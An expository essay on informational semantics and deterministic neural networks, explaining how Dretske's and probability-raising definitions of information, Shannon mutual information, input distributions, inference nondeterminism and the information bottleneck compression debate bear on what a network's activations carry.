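# Where the probabilities come from when a deterministic neural network carries information

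## What it means for a network's activation to carry information

Informational semantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind that explain what a state is about by the information it carries. A tree's growth rings carry information about its age, and a fingerprint on a glass carries information about who held it. According to these theories, a state inside a brain or a machine comes to be about something in much the same way, through a dependable connection with conditions outside it. Most versions define this connection in terms of probability, so that one thing carries information about another when the first fixes, or at least changes, the probability of the second.

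People who study artificial neural networks say, for example, that a certain unit in an image classifier carries information about whether there is grass in the picture. But once a network is trained, its arithmetic is fixed, so the same picture always produces the same numbers. If carrying information is a matter of probabilities, we need to explain which probabilities these are and where they come from.

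### Networks, activations and readouts

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear rule before the next layer does the same. Training means adjusting the weights, usually over a very large number of examples, until the outputs come out as the developers want. After that the weights stay put, and the network computes one fixed function from inputs to outputs. (Chatbots do give different replies to the same question, but that is because the surrounding software draws each word at random from a list of scores. The network's computation of the scores involves no such draw.)

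An activation is the set of numbers, possibly thousands, that the network computes at some layer for a given input. Researchers usually care about a coarser quantity, called a readout, such as whether one unit is on or whether the activation lies far enough along some direction. Activations and readouts can both serve as signals, as gauges and footprints do. The condition at the source is then some fact about the input, for example that the picture contains grass.

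### Dretske's definition

Most later work on the subject starts from Fred Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates its central definition. Let r be a signal, s the source, F a condition that the source may be in, and k whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. Then r carries the information that s is F if and only if

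P(s is F | r, k) = 1, and

P(s is F | k) < 1,

where the upright bar means "given".

Dretske's own example is a fuel gauge. A driver gets into a borrowed car, not knowing when anyone last filled it. For all she knows the tank is empty, so the second line holds. If the gauge works, the needle stands at a quarter only when there is fuel in the tank, so the first line also holds and the reading carries the information that there is some fuel left. If instead the needle sometimes sticks, and the tank is dry one time in twenty when it stands at a quarter, the probability of fuel given the reading is 0.95. By Dretske's definition the reading then doesn't carry the information that there is fuel, even on a day when the tank is full. A driver who filled the tank a minute ago also doesn't get that information from the needle, because k alone already puts the probability of fuel at 1.

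The role of k is easier to see in a guessing game that Stegmann, in *Evolution and information*, borrows from Dretske. A nut lies under one of four shells. The players have lifted the first two and found nothing when a newcomer joins, and nobody tells him those shells are empty. Someone then lifts the third shell, which is also empty. This carries the information that the nut is under the fourth shell for the original players, but not for the newcomer. Dretske regarded this dependence on k as a small concession to the way people talk, and thought information was still perfectly objective. Stegmann is less sure, because what a signal carries now depends partly on who receives it.

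The definition implies that information cannot be false. A signal can carry the information that the tank has fuel only if the tank does have fuel.

Dretske required a probability of exactly 1 partly because he found it unacceptable that a signal could carry two pieces of information but not the pair. With a threshold of 0.9, a signal could make it 0.91 probable that s is F and 0.91 probable that s is G, while the probability of both was below 0.9. A lower threshold would also mean that information could be lost in copying. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A, but if each link has a probability of 0.91, the probability across the whole chain can fall below 0.9. Dretske also wanted information to stay close to knowledge. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know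 that it is red, and in Dretske's view lacks the information that it is.

### The weaker rule

In *Probability and information*, one of the replies printed alongside Dretske's summary, Suppes objected that almost nothing in real science meets such a strict condition. Every particle counter misses some particles and registers others that were never there, yet it would be absurd to conclude that counting experiments convey no information. He thought that information decays along long chains of copies, as one should expect.

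Many later accounts ask for less. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, holds that a signal carries information about a condition when it changes the probability of that condition, relative to a set of background data d. In symbols, r carries information about s's being F when

P(s is F | r, d) ≠ P(s is F | d).

This is the probability-raising rule, though a signal that lowers the probability also counts. Stegmann illustrates it with alarm calls. Suppose a predator is approaching 20% of the time when an animal calls, and never when no animal calls. The call raises the probability of a predator from 0 to 0.2, so it carries information about predators even though four calls in five are false alarms. If a predator were also approaching 20% of the time when no animal calls, the call would not change the probability and would carry no information about them. The sticking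 fuel gauge also carries information under this rule, provided that the driver's starting probability was not 0.95.

### Entropy and mutual information

Both rules apply to one signal and one condition at a time. Communication engineers more often want an average over everything a source might send. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) introduced the mathematics for that.

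Its basic quantity is entropy, which measures how uncertain the state of a source is before any signal arrives. If X can take several values x, each with probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once the receiver has seen the signal Y. The difference between the two is the mutual information:

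I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Shannon works through a small case. A source sends 0s and 1s equally often, so H(X) is 1 bit per symbol. The line garbles one symbol in a hundred, turning a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Whichever symbol arrives, the probability that the source sent that same symbol is 0.99 and the probability that it sent the other is 0.01. Hence

H(X | Y) = −(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01) ≈ 0.081,

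and the mutual information is about 0.919 bits per symbol. One might have guessed 0.99, since 99 symbols in a hundred arrive intact. But the receiver does not know which symbols are the wrong ones, and that ignorance has a cost. A line so noisy that its output had nothing to do with its input would still get half the symbols right by luck, while transmitting no information at all.

Dretske used this theory's probabilities but not its averages. If a person hears that her grandmother has had a stroke and that her daughter is getting married, we can average the amounts of information in the two messages, but there is no average of what they are about. So a figure of 0.919 bits measures how strongly two variables depend on each other, but it does not specify a content. But the figure depends on the same conditional probabilities as Dretske's definition, so any obscurity in those probabilities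 also affects the figure.

### Forward and inverse probabilities

Two conditional probabilities relate a source and a signal. The forward conditional probability is the probability of the signal given the condition at the source, such as the probability that the needle stands at a quarter given that there is fuel. The inverse conditional probability is the probability of the condition given the signal, such as the probability that there is fuel given that the needle stands at a quarter. Both are 0.99 in Shannon's example, but they can differ greatly in other cases.

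Now suppose the line stays the same and only the source changes, so that it sends a 1 just once in a thousand symbols. Out of 100,000 symbols, 100 are 1s, and 99 of them arrive as 1s. The other 99,900 are 0s, and the line turns 999 of them into 1s. The receiver therefore sees 1,098 1s, of which only 99 were sent as 1s. The forward probability of receiving a 1, given that the source sent one, is still 0.99, but the inverse probability that the source sent a 1, given that one arrived, has fallen to about 0.09.

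Bayes' theorem gives the general relation:

P(condition | signal) = P(signal | condition) × P(condition) / P(signal).

The inverse probability, P(condition | signal), depends in part on the forward probability, P(signal | condition), and on P(condition), which is how common the condition is at the source. The condition's rarity stops mattering only if the signal never occurs without the condition, because the inverse probability is then 1 however rare the condition is.

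Dretske's definition uses the inverse kind, the probability that s is F given r, and Scarantino's rule has the same form. This choice makes sense because a receiver has the signal and wants to learn about the source. It also means that inspecting an instrument will not, in general, settle what information its readings carry. A mechanic can learn the forward probabilities very exactly by filling and draining a tank and noting where the needle goes, but the inverse probabilities also depend on how often drivers let the tank run dry, which these tests don't show.

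### What kind of probability?

All of these calculations start from probabilities that somebody must supply, because the mathematical theory does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains that the standard axioms require probabilities to lie between 0 and 1 and to add up for outcomes that exclude one another. The axioms give 1 to what is bound to happen and 0 to what cannot happen, but leave the other starting values open. Lengths and areas, suitably scaled, obey the same axioms even though they are not probabilities.

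An interpretation of probability is an account of what makes a probability statement true. In a frequency interpretation, a probability is the proportion of cases of some kind, actual or imagined, in which an outcome occurs. In a propensity interpretation, it is the strength of a physical set-up's tendency to produce the outcome. In a degree-of-belief interpretation, it is how confident an agent is that the outcome will occur.

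According to the philosophy blog The Informational Turn, Dretske's book largely leaves open which of these he meant, assuming an objective interpretation without arguing for one. An example from the same blog helps show why the choice matters. A clock stops at 6.30 in the evening, and the next day someone happens to glance at it at exactly that time. The blog puts the probability that the clock is right at 1/1440, by treating every minute of the day as equally likely. But suppose that the only person who ever consults this clock always comes home at exactly 6.30 and looks at it then. Counted over her glances, the probability is 1. Nothing about the clock favours either figure, so anyone who says that its face does or does not carry the information that it is 6.30 must have chosen between them.

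Loewer (1983), in *Information and belief*, another reply to Dretske, argued that no standard interpretation of probability supplies the probabilities that Dretske's theory needs. Degrees of belief, as Stegmann explains, would make the theory circular, since Dretske hoped to explain belief through information. Propensities run from cause to effect, and an alarm call has no tendency to bring about the predator. Frequencies don't presuppose minds, but they would let a regular coincidence carry information, which Dretske denied. If A happened to telephone B whenever C telephoned D, counting cases would give A's call a probability of 1 when D's phone rang. Dretske thought the ringing would still carry no information about A's call, because no law connects the two. The philosopher Hilmi Demir named this difficulty the probability interpretation problem.

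The problem can seem minor for gauges and alarm calls, because needles stick and animals take fright at nothing, which gives the probabilities at least some chance events to describe. A trained network has no chance in its own workings. Shannon used "noise" for cases in which the same transmitted signal can arrive in different forms, and "distortion" for cases in which a given signal always arrives in the same form, however altered. In those terms, a network distorts its input but adds no noise. Shannon also considered a machine that computes the successive digits of π. Its output contains no element of chance, so its entropy is zero and there is nothing to transmit, since a second machine at the other end could compute the same digits. Similarly, given the complete input, every activation in a network has a probability of 0 or 1. The claim that a unit carries information about grass needs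 a different probability, that of grass given that the unit is on. If every step between the picture and the unit is fixed, what does that probability describe, and what determines its value?

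## How a fixed function takes its probabilities from its inputs

Let f be the function that a trained network computes from an input x to an activation, or to a readout taken from one, and let t be a value that f can take. Because the function is fixed,

P(t | x) = 1 if f(x) = t, and P(t | x) = 0 if not.

To get any other number, we have to stop specifying the input completely and say only how likely the various inputs are. If P(x) is the weight that an input distribution gives to the input x, then

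P(t) = Σ P(x), summed over every x for which f(x) = t.

The inputs in this sum make up the preimage of t. An input's weight here is its probability, not one of the weights stored inside the network. If there are ten possible pictures, each with a weight of 0.1, and three of them turn a certain unit on, the probability that the unit is on is 0.3. The network's arithmetic determines which three pictures turn it on, but the weight of 0.1 comes from outside the network.

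Engineers who estimate how often a network will misbehave already define probability this way. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) consider a language model that always outputs its highest-scoring token (a word or piece of a word). They define the probability of a particular output as the probability that an input drawn from a specified distribution D produces it. In their experiments, this probability is between one in a billion and one in 100,000, too low to measure by trying random inputs. Because the final activation determines all the scores, the same quantity is also the probability that this activation falls in a certain region. They estimate it by fitting a distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce, and they acknowledge that a poor fit makes the estimate less accurate.

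The paper that first set up this problem, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), allows the input distribution D to be any distribution that can be formally specified. *BaB-prob* (2025), which is about proving that a network's outputs meet a requirement with high probability, also starts from a fixed network and a prescribed input distribution. The probability of an output is undefined until someone specifies the input distribution, and it can be very different under another distribution. Parulekar and Liu point out that a failure that is very rare in training can become much more common in use, for instance when users write prompts designed to provoke it.

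### From an activation back to the input

Informational semantics usually needs the inverse conditional probability, P(F | t), where F is some condition and t is the signal. Suppose first that F is a property of the input itself. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(F | t) = (weight of the inputs in the preimage of t that are F) / (weight of the whole preimage of t).

The network determines which inputs enter this fraction, and the input distribution determines how much each of them counts.

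If the preimage contains only one input, its weight cancels and the fraction is 0 or 1. This is normally the case for the complete activations of language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that transformers, the kind of network behind most chatbots, almost surely produce different activations at the last token for two different prompts, given random starting weights and ordinary training. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts that shared an activation. Exceptions can arise if, for example, engineers round the model's numbers coarsely to save memory.

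So a complete activation can carry the information, in Dretske's strict sense, that the prompt mentions grass, whatever the distribution of prompts, as long as this was not certain beforehand. But the prompt carries that information too, and so would any scrambled copy from which one could recover the original. A readout such as one unit being on can result from an enormous number of inputs, and if some of them mention grass and others don't, the distribution of prompts matters.

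### Conditions in the world behind the input

Fuel, predators and cows are part of the state of the world, not properties of an input. The same picture could come from a field with a real cow or one with a life-size plastic cow, so a distribution over pictures alone doesn't determine how probable a real cow is. That requires a joint distribution, which gives a probability to each combination of a state of the world and an input.

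Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, give the general formula. For a finite set of inputs it comes to

P(F | t) = Σ P(F | x) P(t | x) P(x) / Σ P(t | x) P(x),

where both sums run over all inputs. In a fixed network P(t | x) is either 1 or 0, so it only picks out the preimage. What remains is an average of P(F | x) over the preimage, in which each input counts according to its weight. Suppose two pictures turn a unit on, with weights 0.3 and 0.1. If the probability of a real cow is 0.98 given the first picture and 0.5 given the second, then its probability given that the unit is on is (0.3 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5) / 0.4 = 0.86.

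The formula assumes that the world affects the network only through its input, so once we know the input, the activation adds no information about the world. An activation therefore cannot have more mutual information with a condition in the world than the input has.

Even a complete activation, which only one prompt can produce, can therefore leave us uncertain about the world. If someone types that her daughter is six, the probability that she has a six-year-old daughter depends on how often people type that sentence when it is false. We cannot learn that frequency by studying the network.

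### A unit that detects grass

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial labelling service. For cows on an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the usual explanation. If most cows in the training data stand on grass, a network can label them successfully by detecting grass, but this method fails for cows on a beach.

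In an idealised version, a unit is on exactly when there is grass in the picture, and every picture shows either grass or sand, with or without a cow. We also assume that the picture is always enough to tell whether there is a cow, which rules out plastic cows. The table gives four possible mixes of pictures and what follows from each.

| Mix | Cow on grass | Cow on sand | No cow, grass | No cow, sand | P(cow given on) | Mutual information between unit and cows |
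|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training mix | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.531 bits |
| Even mix | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Reversed mix | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.531 bits |
| Perfect sample | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 bit |

In the training mix, pictures with grass have a total weight of 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, and those that also contain a cow have a weight of 0.45, so P(cow | on) = 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. By the same reasoning the probability of a cow is 0.1 when the unit is off. In every mix half of the pictures contain a cow, which makes the initial uncertainty 1 bit. Whether the unit is on or off, the uncertainty left over in the training mix is

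−(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.469 bits,

and 1 − 0.469 = 0.531. The reversed mix gives the same figure because a unit that reliably indicates the absence of cows reduces uncertainty just as much as one that reliably indicates their presence. In the even mix the unit is no help at all with cows.

The network and P(grass | on) = 1 are the same in all four rows. By Dretske's definition, the perfect sample is the only one in which the unit carries the information that there is a cow. By Scarantino's rule, it carries information about cows in every mix except the even one.

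The forward probability P(on | cow) also changes, and is 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 1 in the four mixes. A mechanic could learn the fuel gauge's forward probabilities by testing the gauge. Tests of the network alone can establish that grass turns the unit on and sand does not, but they can't give P(on | cow), because that depends on how often the cows in the pictures are standing on grass.

Researchers have built real data sets along these lines. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) describes one called Waterbirds, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, while in the test set each kind is split evenly between the two backgrounds. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds on water in the training set, and 642 waterbirds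 and 2,255 landbirds on water in the test set.

If a unit were on exactly when the background was water, the probability that the bird was a waterbird when the unit was on would therefore be about 0.85 in the training set, which agrees with the 0.852 in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023). In the test set, the probability would be about 0.22, the same as the overall proportion of waterbirds, because the background there doesn't affect how likely a waterbird is. By the same counts, the unit would have about 0.54 bits of mutual information with the kind of bird in the training set and none in the test set.

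Real classifiers are more complicated than the grass unit, whose simplicity makes the arithmetic easy to follow. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 categories on 20 different backgrounds each. They then tested CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text. Its accuracy fell by 23.78 percentage points on average, but the drop ranged from almost nothing in some categories to more than 50 points in others. The researchers attributed only 9.1% of CLIP's errors on ordinary photographs to the background. A far larger share were confusions between categories that look alike, such as two kinds of ape.

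### What the weights can change

The first three mixes in the table have the same support, because all four kinds of picture are possible in each. The perfect sample has a smaller support, since it has no pictures of cows on sand or of grass without cows, and this difference matters more than any difference among the numbers.

Take any finite support that includes at least one input in the preimage of t. (Finite sets are enough here, because a digital computer can represent only finitely many different inputs.) There are three cases:

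- If every supported input in the preimage is F, then P(F | t) = 1 under every weighting of the support.
- If no supported input in the preimage is F, then P(F | t) = 0 under every weighting.
- If the preimage contains both kinds, then P(F | t) can take any value strictly between 0 and 1, depending on the weighting, but can never equal 0 or 1.

In the first case, the numerator and denominator of the preimage fraction are the same sum, and in the second, the numerator is zero. In the third, choose any p strictly between 0 and 1 and give the preimage a total weight of m, where m is 1 if the preimage contains every supported input and strictly between 0 and 1 otherwise. Divide pm among its F-inputs and (1 − p)m among its other inputs, and spread the remaining 1 − m over the supported inputs outside it, so that every supported input has positive weight. Then P(F | t) = pm / m = p. The fraction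 cannot be 0 or 1, because the preimage includes inputs of both kinds and each has positive weight.

For instance, to make the probability of a cow 0.7 when the grass unit is on, we could give cows on grass a weight of 0.35 and grass without cows a weight of 0.15. Other weights could raise the probability to 0.999999, but it reaches 1 only if we treat grass without cows as impossible, as in the perfect sample. The result also covers conditions in the world if we apply it to combinations of a world state and an input. If a picture of a plastic cow could turn the unit on, the probability of a real cow stays below 1, however unlikely the plastic cow is.

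Dretske's definition therefore depends only on which inputs are possible, not on how common they are. Its first line requires that every possible input in the preimage be F. Its second line, that F not be certain in advance, requires that some possible input not be F. The strict rule has the advantage that someone applying it never has to choose between the training mix and the reversed mix. But they must still decide which inputs count as possible, and counting a single odd picture as possible can change the result.

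If a rule requires only a change in probability, the weights usually matter. When all four kinds of picture are possible, we can choose weights that make the grass unit raise the probability of a cow, lower it or leave it unchanged. The exception is when one combination is missing. For example, if cows never stand on sand, but grass and sand can both occur without cows, turning the unit on raises the probability of a cow under every weighting, because a cow is impossible when the unit is off. The same is true of Stegmann's alarm calls, because no predator approaches without a call. So the support sometimes determines whether a signal raises a probability, but the size of the increase still depends on the weights.

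### Randomness when a network runs

All of this assumes that the same input always produces the same activation. There are several reasons to doubt that, at least for networks in commercial use.

The most familiar source of variation is the software's random choice of each token. This choice comes after the activations for that step, so it cannot make them random. However, the software then adds the token to the text and feeds the result back in as the next input. The activations fifty tokens into the reply are therefore uncertain if we know only the user's question, but fixed if we know the full text up to that point.

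In this case, the system supplies some of the probabilities itself, because the scores determine how likely each continuation is. But these probabilities are only for the model's own words, and don't establish how often users ask about cows or whether the user who sent this message owns one.

Dropout is another candidate. This common training method switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them, but it normally stops when training ends. In *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) treat a deterministic function as the typical case because they are concerned with the function used at test time.

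Rounding is a subtler source. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

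When a language model's results vary for the same input, the usual cause is batching. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch can affect the order of the additions, so a user can get slightly different numbers depending on how busy the server is. A common explanation had been that the many cores of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this has little to do with the variation. Language models seldom compute their scores with operations that depend on which core finishes first, and the lab got identical answers when it repeated the same matrix multiplication a thousand times.

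The laboratory tested this by sending a large model, Qwen3-235B, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with random sampling switched off, so that the software always took the highest-scoring token. The model still produced 80 different replies, the most common of which occurred 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the laboratory replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

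The later *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from LMSYS, also treats varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem, and describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, LMSYS's widely used server software. *DiFR* (2025) points to an effect beyond rounding in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks. The other requests in the batch can affect which sub-networks a token goes through.

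The problem also persists in new software. In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) examined kernels written by AI systems. A kernel is a small program that carries out a single operation on a graphics processor. They call a kernel batch-invariant if, on the same hardware and software, an unchanged input gives exactly the same output whatever else is in the batch. Of the 83 released kernels to which this test applied, 19 failed.

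So a network on a busy server is almost always a fixed function of the user's input together with the rest of the batch, the hardware and the software, rather than of the user's input alone. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) similarly describes a computation that can be deterministic for a given batch but can vary with the batch in which a request lands. If c stands for all these circumstances other than the user's input x, then P(t | x) is the total probability of the values of c for which f(x, c) = t. This probability may lie between 0 and 1, but only because somebody has put a probability distribution on server traffic, so the probabilities still come from the inputs if "input" includes c.

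These are also the wrong probabilities for the purpose. They describe how an activation varies for a fixed picture, but the claim about cows concerns the range of pictures that produce a given activation. Suppose that rounding flips the grass unit one time in a thousand, whatever the picture. P(cow | on) then falls from 0.9 to 0.8992 in the training mix and rises from 0.1 to 0.1008 in the reversed mix. The noise shifts this probability by less than 0.001, while changing the mix shifts it by about 0.8. No one would say that the laboratory's software removed the information from a model's activations by making them repeatable, since a unit that no longer flips at random is, if anything, a better indicator of grass.

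Noise can matter under Dretske's strict rule, though, because the rule requires a probability of 1. With one flip in a thousand, P(grass | on) in these mixes is 0.999, so the unit no longer carries the information that there is grass, just as the sticking gauge didn't carry the information that there was fuel. Real rounding errors are mostly tiny and would flip the unit only for pictures that bring it very close to its threshold. Whether they lower the probability below 1 therefore depends on whether any such picture is possible.

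## Why mutual information breaks down in deterministic networks

Rounding errors barely change what a single on/off unit indicates about cows. But when researchers began plotting how much information whole layers carry about the input, their results depended on much coarser rounding that they had applied themselves.

### The dispute over compression

*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) tries to explain why large networks do well on new examples instead of memorising the old ones. It starts from the information bottleneck, a method for summarising data that Tishby and others introduced in 1999. Under this method, a good summary T of an input X has high mutual information with Y, the thing we want to predict, and low mutual information with X. In an image classifier, Y is the correct label, so an ideal layer would keep whatever helps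 to identify cows and discard irrelevant details such as the shapes of the clouds.

Their main experiment used a small network whose input was 12 binary digits. They treated all 4,096 possible inputs as equally likely. The network had up to seven hidden layers, narrowing from 12 units to 2. Each hidden unit applied the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. To calculate the information in a layer, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each unit's output fell into. They repeated the training 50 times with different starting weights and training examples.

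For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Then, for most of the training, their information about the input fell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this the compression phase and believed it largely explained why the networks did not overfit. They attributed the compression to random fluctuations in training, which arise because each weight update uses only a small batch of examples.

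Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result with the original code, then replaced the tanh activation function with ReLU, a common function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The ReLU layers showed no compression. Tanh networks still compressed when every training step used all the examples, which removes the random fluctuations. The team also found that compression and good performance on new examples could each occur without the other.

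They attributed the compression in tanh networks to the growth of the weights. Large weights push tanh's outputs towards −1 and 1, where the function is flat and many different inputs fall into the same outermost bin. The evidence on ReLU is mixed, since *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports both phases in a deeper ReLU network trained on handwritten digits. But the tanh plots had a more basic problem, because the quantity on their horizontal axis could not have fallen.

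### Why the true value is infinite or constant

Suppose an input is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a unit copies it. If we divide the unit's range into m equal bins, each has a probability of 1/m, so the binned output has an entropy of log₂ m bits. The input determines the bin, so this is also the mutual information between the input and the binned output. With 1,024 bins it is 10 bits, and every halving of the bin width adds another bit.

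Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that the mutual information of two continuous variables is the limit of such binned values as the bin size shrinks to zero. Here the limit is infinite because an exact real number has infinitely many digits and the copy preserves all of them. Replacing the copy with tanh squeezes the outputs together, but different inputs still give different outputs, so in principle one could recover every digit of the input.

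Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved a general version. It has two conditions:

- At least part of the input's distribution must be continuous, with a probability density that is itself continuous on some closed and bounded set.
- The activation function must either have a continuous and strictly positive slope everywhere, as tanh does, or be bi-Lipschitz, which means that it never stretches or shrinks the distance between two numbers by more than some fixed factor.

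The mutual information between the input and every hidden layer is then infinite for almost every choice of weights. The exceptions, such as setting all the weights to zero, have zero total volume in the space of possible weights. The theorem covers leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers, but not ordinary ReLU, which can collapse a whole range of inputs to 0 and so can leave the information finite. Amjad and Geiger advise against estimating mutual information from data when the theorem applies, because the true value is infinite and any finite estimate depends on the estimator and the data set.

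Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby avoided infinity by using a finite list of inputs, but then a different problem arises. With n equally likely inputs, H(X) = log₂ n. If no two of them produce the same activation, the activation identifies the input, so H(X | T) = 0 and

I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X | T) = log₂ n.

The network's weights do not appear in the result. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that when the activation function is strictly increasing, the map from a finite set of inputs to activations is one-to-one for all weights outside a set of zero volume. In the 2017 experiment, every hidden layer therefore had log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits of information about the input throughout training. The rises and falls in the plots came from the bins, and the curves converged to 12 bits when Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation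 with narrower bins. Saxe and colleagues also found that most layers stayed at 12 bits at the computer's full precision.

If the activation function can map different inputs to the same activation, as ReLU can, the mutual information may change during training. But according to Amjad and Geiger, it changes only in jumps, when two inputs start or stop sharing an activation.

The constant depends entirely on the input distribution. With 10,000 different, equally weighted pictures, a one-to-one layer has 13.3 bits of information about its input, and with 20,000 it has 14.3 bits, even if its weights are random. In the cow-and-grass example, the network affected the mutual information by determining which pictures turned the unit on. Here each preimage contains only one input, so every one-to-one layer gives the same value for a given input distribution.

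A layer's information about the label is always finite, because it cannot exceed the label's entropy. But a one-to-one layer has exactly as much of this information as the input does, about 0.99 bits in the 2017 experiment. An untrained one-to-one layer would have the same amount, even if no simple rule could extract the label from it.

### Prompts and the full activations of language models

Prompts are discrete, so in language models the mutual information is constant rather than infinite. The one-to-one theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues applies to decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the tokens before it. It assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and component functions that are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that tanh has but ReLU lacks. The starting weights must be drawn randomly from a continuous distribution, and training must take finitely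 many gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof uses the squared distance between the final activations of two different prompts at the last token. This distance is a real-analytic function of the weights, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The researchers construct one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore make the prompts collide with probability 0. The researchers then show that a training step cannot flatten the continuous distribution of the weights onto a set with no volume. Since there are only finitely many prompts, the result holds for all pairs at once. An engineer could still force a collision, for example by giving two tokens the same list of numbers at the network's input.

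So a full activation uniquely determines its prompt, and its mutual information with the prompt equals the entropy of the prompt distribution we assume. Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts in practice. Their algorithm used the activations at every position in one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small to reconstruct 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, with every token correct. The distribution of prompts still matters for coarser readouts and for conditions other than the prompt.

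The theorem treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers store them with finite precision, so it cannot hold without exception on a computer. An activation of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, as in Llama-3.1-8B, there are more possible prompts of about 3,900 tokens than possible activations, so some of these prompts must share a last-token activation.

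Nearly all of these prompts would be gibberish, and finding such a pair may be very hard. Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts in their sample with the closest activations, added every possible next token to each, and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs in each of two models. In separate tests, they also found none in models with weights cut to 4 bits. Under Dretske's strict rule, whether a full activation carries the information that its prompt mentions grass can therefore depend on whether gibberish counts as possible input.

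### How bins and noise give finite answers

*Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) recommends using a noisy or binned version of the layer whenever a continuous activation is a fixed function of a continuous input. Binning replaces the activation with a readout, the list of bins into which the units' outputs fall. Only once the bins are chosen do the network and the input distribution determine the mutual information.

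A small example shows how much this choice matters. A unit computes tanh(wx), where x is −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability. The four outputs differ for every positive weight w, so the true mutual information is always 2 bits. Suppose w grows during training. The table gives the binned mutual information, in bits, for several bin widths.

| Bins between −1 and 1 | w = 0.2 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 4 |
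|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bins, width 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 bins, width 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 bins, width 0.067 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 bins, width 0.01 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| No binning | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When w is 2, the inputs 1 and 3 give outputs of about 0.964 and 0.99999. With 30 bins, the top bin runs from 0.933 to 1 and contains both. The two negative inputs also share the bottom bin, so the readout has two equally likely values and the information is 1 bit. With 200 bins, the top bin starts at 0.99, so the two positive inputs fall in different bins, as do the two negative ones, and the information is back to 2 bits. A researcher using 4 bins would report that the unit compresses early in training, one using 200 bins would report that it compresses late, and one using 2 bins would report no compression.

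The spacing of the bins matters as well as their number. Saxe and colleagues spaced them evenly along the input to tanh instead of its output, which puts many narrow bins near output values of −1 and 1. Most layers of the same network then showed no compression.

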